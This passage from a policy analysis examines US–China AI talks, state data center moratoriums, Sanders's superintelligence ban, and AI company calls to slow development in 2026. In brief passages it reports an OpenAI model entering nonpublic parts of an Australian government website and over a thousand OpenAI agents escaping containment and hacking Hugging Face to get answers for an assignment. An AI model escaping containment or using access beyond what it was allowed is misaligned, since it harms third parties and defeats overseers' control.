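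Beijing's approval also doesn't make a policy bad. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union publicized racial segregation in the United States to embarrass a rival, and Americans were still right to end segregation. The merits of a moratorium don't depend on whether its supporters are sincere or whether China paid for some of their leaflets. Singham's donations don't affect how much a halt would reduce the American lead.

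To show that China drove the opposition, investigators would need evidence that Chinese officials paid for or directed work against data centers, such as bank records of money going from a Chinese government body to a group's campaign, or messages in which officials chose the campaign's targets. The House subpoenas might produce such records. Such evidence would justify prosecutions or stricter disclosure rules, but it would not show that the campaign had changed anyone's mind.

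To measure how much foreign help increased the opposition, researchers would have to estimate how much there would have been without it. They could compare the 21 places where the Party for Socialism and Liberation campaigned with similar places where it did not, and check whether residents had organized before the party arrived. Platforms could publish how many people in a county saw posts from Chinese accounts before a vote on a data center. Any comparison would have to account for activists tending to go where residents are already angry, which would make the party look more effective than it was.

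## US–China talks and wider calls to slow AI, May to December 2026

While Republicans in Congress investigated whether China was stirring up opposition to data centers, the Trump administration was talking to China about AI. By December the two governments had started a dialogue, agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to Trump, endorsed "minimum guardrails" that they had not defined. Neither had offered to slow AI development. In the same months New York halted permits for large data centers, Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown. People who argued that slowing AI would help China now had to respond to all of these proposals as well as the moratorium bill.

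### Sanders's proposals and the Beijing summit

In a statement from his office on May 11, three days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Sanders listed what he wanted from the talks. Besides the exchange between scientists, he asked the two presidents to ensure that AI models are "safe and effective" and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence. The statement did not mention data centers. That made the list easier for China to consider, because neither country has superintelligence to give up, while a freeze on construction would preserve the American lead.

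The agenda in Beijing was narrower. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed major software flaws, and banks were rushing to repair them. Both governments need to protect their banks from criminals, and they could agree on such a protocol without giving up any compute.

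Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that he did not want to stifle innovation. He planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". This sounds more like asking China to adopt American rules than negotiating joint ones.

In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In mid-September, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the US and China had signed nothing since May.

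### The autumn meetings

The talks resumed in New York in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI. The ministry was presumably counting only the new series, since officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

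Trump was less enthusiastic in public. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that Xi was open to some boundaries. But Xi talked about both developing and managing AI, and his reported remarks included no offer to slow down.

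After the summit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not a negotiation over the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government still used "AI" in its own statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

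The Associated Press saw no major breakthrough in the US–China talks, though some experts thought the working groups could keep future problems from escalating (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. China called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing the technology (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

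In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects.

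EconoTimes also found that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after a warning. These details matter because a government could mistake an accident for an attack. In June, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered nonpublic parts of a health statistics website run by the government of Australia, an American ally. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had ordered it, and an early call from Washington could help. The channel could prevent a crisis even if both countries developed AI as fast as they could.

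Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting that year. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

### Does China talk only because it is behind?

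Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were in the lead. If he is right, a long unilateral pause would gradually remove China's reason to negotiate, and Sanders's bill would make the treaty Sanders wants harder to get.

The talks can't confirm this, because the United States was ahead in AI during all of them, including those in Geneva, and nobody has seen how China behaves when it leads.

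The Cold War offers some evidence against Bessent. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is behind may prefer to catch up before it bargains. That would fit the fear of being locked into second place that Tong Zhao found among Chinese strategists.

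Bessent's claim is more convincing if the leverage comes from chips. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and the United States can grant them because its companies design the best chips. The country would keep that advantage for some time after data center construction stopped. A short pause would therefore do little to weaken American negotiators' position, but a pause of four or five years could weaken it a great deal.

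The bill's export ban would strengthen this leverage by keeping American chips scarce in China, but it would also stop American negotiators from offering them in return for anything short of comparable laws. A president who wanted a limited deal, such as inspections of the largest data centers, would have less to trade. Selling China large numbers of H200s without getting anything in return would also weaken the American position, as Bessent's argument implies.

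So far the American lead in AI has gained the United States little. China has its own reasons to want a prompt warning about an escaped American model, so it might have agreed to the incident channel even if it had been ahead. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Xi met Trump anyway. Either Beijing wanted more from the relationship than chips, or the guardrails were too vague for it to bother withholding its agreement.

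### How far the talks vindicated Sanders

Sanders was right that talking to China about AI could be useful. Bessent had attacked him in April for seeking foreign advice on AI, but by November was planning to exchange testing methods with the Chinese government. Sanders had proposed similar sharing of technical information in May, although the two governments have not announced any red lines.

Some former American officials supported the talks, arguing that they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China could learn about American weaknesses in the same way, so the benefit depends on what each side reveals.

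The talks did not show that Sanders was right to call for a halt. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes Bessent's dialogue as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development". If Trump described China's position correctly in September, the critics were right that China would not pause. But Trump himself wanted to avoid new rules, which gave him an obvious reason to say that Xi agreed.

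A better test would be for the United States to offer to stop if China did. No public statement suggests that American officials made such an offer, and they did not want a halt anyway. As far as the public record shows, Krueger's complaint that the United States had never told other countries to stop was still true in December.

### New York and other states

States were quicker than Congress to restrict data centers. In July New York became the first state to halt permits for large ones, according to the Roll Call opinion piece *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), which also counted more than 300 communities in 44 states with moratoriums or bans. Texas had paused new connections to its grid while regulators audited the backlog. In August, WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* reported that fourteen other states had considered restrictions.

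The argument that a moratorium would help China is weaker against a single state's moratorium than against one passed by Congress. A company that can't build in New York can build in Ohio, so the country's total compute hardly changes. That changes if enough states act, or if the states with spare land and power do. Electricity already limits how fast American companies can build, so a long pause in Texas could easily affect competition with China more than New York's halt.

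Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro instead signed an executive order that requires developers seeking state permits to make legally binding commitments on energy costs, the environment, worker training and openness with the public. They must also get local approval before the state's environmental agency will review their applications. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) called these requirements some of the toughest so far.

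The order covers several conditions in Sanders's bill but lets construction continue. If it works, it will support Omaar's argument that narrower rules can deal with the local harms. The order does not address the danger that AI could escape human control, which had become Sanders's main concern by the autumn.

### From data centers to superintelligence

On September 3 Sanders announced a plan to permanently ban superintelligence and repeated his demand for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive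 Caucus, joined him as a sponsor.

Sanders said the legislation would direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. This would fill an important gap in the data center bill, which has no such instruction. But Sanders had not released the full text when he announced the plan, and directing the government to seek an agreement does not guarantee one.

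A ban on superintelligence alone would affect the contest with China very differently from the pause, because American companies could keep building data centers, improving ordinary AI products and selling them abroad. If China ignored the ban, the United States would still have most of its AI industry and could reconsider. It would be difficult to verify compliance and to draw the line between ordinary AI and superintelligence.

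The pause in advanced AI development would put the American lead at more risk than the data center bill would. The bill would let developers keep training new models in existing data centers, while the pause would stop much of that work immediately. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States could lose its lead in models within a year if it paused alone, even though it would still have far more compute. If Sanders is right about the danger, the pause would also do more than the bill to delay it.

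Sanders seems to have wanted China to stop too. On September 15 he urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, at an event organized by Tegmark's group, the Future of Life Institute. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke after Sanders and wanted almost the opposite policy on China. Bannon called for the United States to "quarantine" its entire AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home, with "no chips" for China.

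Sanders and Bannon were closer on chips than this suggests, because Sanders's bill would probably cut China off from American AI hardware. Under Bannon's plan, the United States would try to slow China while regulating its own companies, which addresses the China objection. But Chinese developers could keep using the chips they have and the ones Huawei makes. If AI is as dangerous as both men believe, Americans would still need a way to stop those developers.

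### The companies' proposals

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The objection that slowing down would help China has little force against this request, because developing a way to slow down, or to check that others have, does not reduce the US lead.

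In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) contrasted the AI chiefs' position with that of Trump, who wanted acceleration.

Amodei explained how other countries might join when he and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on September 23. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global system for warning of incidents. Starting small is a sensible response to the enforcement problem he had raised at Davos, because governments could test their verification methods before much depended on them.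 But it may be too slow if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. This weakens the common claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down. It is less useful against the objection that a slowdown would help China, because when one American company slows down, the others can keep the country ahead.

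In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

How much such a wait would reduce the American lead depends on how close China is. If the best Chinese model were six months behind, a single wait would use up between a third and a half of the lead if American progress stopped completely. The actual loss would be smaller, because the companies could still use their older models and do other research, and Chinese developers who learn by copying American models would have less to copy. But if the law required a wait for every generation of models and China had no similar rule, the lead could shrink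 a little each time. Tighter chip controls, which Anthropic also wants, would offset some of that.

Amodei's plan is therefore a unilateral slowdown, but a much smaller one than Sanders's. The aim is to give up some of the American lead to improve safety, but not all of it.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The complaint has some merit because, as Roytburg pointed out, a few rich companies could most easily meet demands for extensive testing and verification. That is a reason to write the rules carefully, but the companies could still be right about the danger.

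Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council a different warning. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model. Customers could likewise turn to Chinese AI if American rules made American models less useful. This supports the economic version of the China objection, which applies to safety rules as well as halts.

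Other countries were also suspicious of safety rules. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many of these countries would probably see the export ban in Sanders's bill as such an instrument, which would make it harder for the United States to win their support for a global agreement.

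### The China objection restated

As local bans spread, former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, and Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, adapted the China objection to those bans in the September 21 opinion piece in Roll Call. They accepted that people had "honest concerns" about water, electricity and siting, but called outright bans "an existential threat to American competitiveness and national security". They wanted faster permits, a better grid and a single national AI law in place of many state ones.

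They gave more evidence about China than most of the March critics had. They wrote that Beijing's new five-year plan sets a $1.4 trillion target for the AI industry and that China is preparing to double its data center capacity by 2030. These figures show that China intends to keep building, but they are weaker evidence that it would overtake the United States. Doubling in four years is growth of about 19 percent a year, while Huawei's 2026 output alone would raise China's AI compute by 44 percent. The comparison is rough, because much data center capacity is not used for AI and newer chips do more with the same power. But China's bottleneck is still its supply of chips, which building more data centers will not increase.

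Chambliss and Conrad also wrote that a ban "does not stop AI from being built" and only deprives a community of jobs and tax revenue. If the project goes to another American town, they are right about the jobs, but national security does not suffer. If it goes to China or is never built, security might suffer, but then the ban did stop something from being built in the United States. Their security argument works only if there are so many bans that companies run out of good American sites. That was a reasonable worry with more than 300 communities restricting construction, but they did not estimate how much the bans had reduced American compute.

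The administration used stronger language about the stakes. In early September Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this would mean that no danger from AI, however great, could justify any risk of falling behind. Bessent's plans were more moderate, since he was about to discuss safety with the Chinese.

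Trump stated a milder condition in early November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Many of the proposals in this dispute would meet that condition. Requirements to test models before release would delay American companies by weeks or months, and even a one-year halt in construction would probably leave the United States well ahead in compute. Sanders's bill might not meet it, because Congress could leave the halt in place for many years. A fixed end date would address much of Trump's stated objection, although he gave no sign of wanting a halt of any length.

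### After the midterm elections

After the Democrats won in November, Sanders again demanded that they act on AI. In *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*, Tangermann (2026) thought most Americans were on Sanders's side, citing midterm results in which voters from both parties united against data centers. The victory gave Sanders more allies in Congress but did not change who was negotiating with China.

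The economy soon became a bigger part of the dispute. In late November, Sanders faced the argument on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that stopping all AI data centers at once would cause an immediate recession. He answered that the companies should have thought of that before investing "massive amounts of money" in a technology their own leaders called dangerous. He said he was well aware of AI's significant effect on the economy, and added, "Reap what you sow."

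Sanders accepted that the economy depended heavily on AI and did not dispute the prediction of a recession. He did not quite admit that a ban could cause one, despite Townhall's headline, *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026). But his reply was poor, because a recession would hurt construction workers and people with retirement savings as well as the companies he blamed, and the bill has no provision to help those workers and savers.

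A recession would also affect the contest with China by reducing the money available for chips, research and the armed forces. Companies might be slow to resume building after Congress lifted the halt, so the damage to the American lead could outlast the halt itself.

But construction could slow down without any law. Tangermann described fears that spending on data centers was a bubble, and quoted Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who said the only question was whether the recession would be "soft" or "something more dramatic". If investors stopped paying for new data centers, American compute would grow much more slowly whatever Congress did, so a moratorium would reduce the US lead by less. However, investors could start funding construction again within a few months, while companies under a moratorium would have to wait for Congress to act.

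At the start of December, Sanders was still calling for a halt and the administration still opposed one. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) and ABC News.
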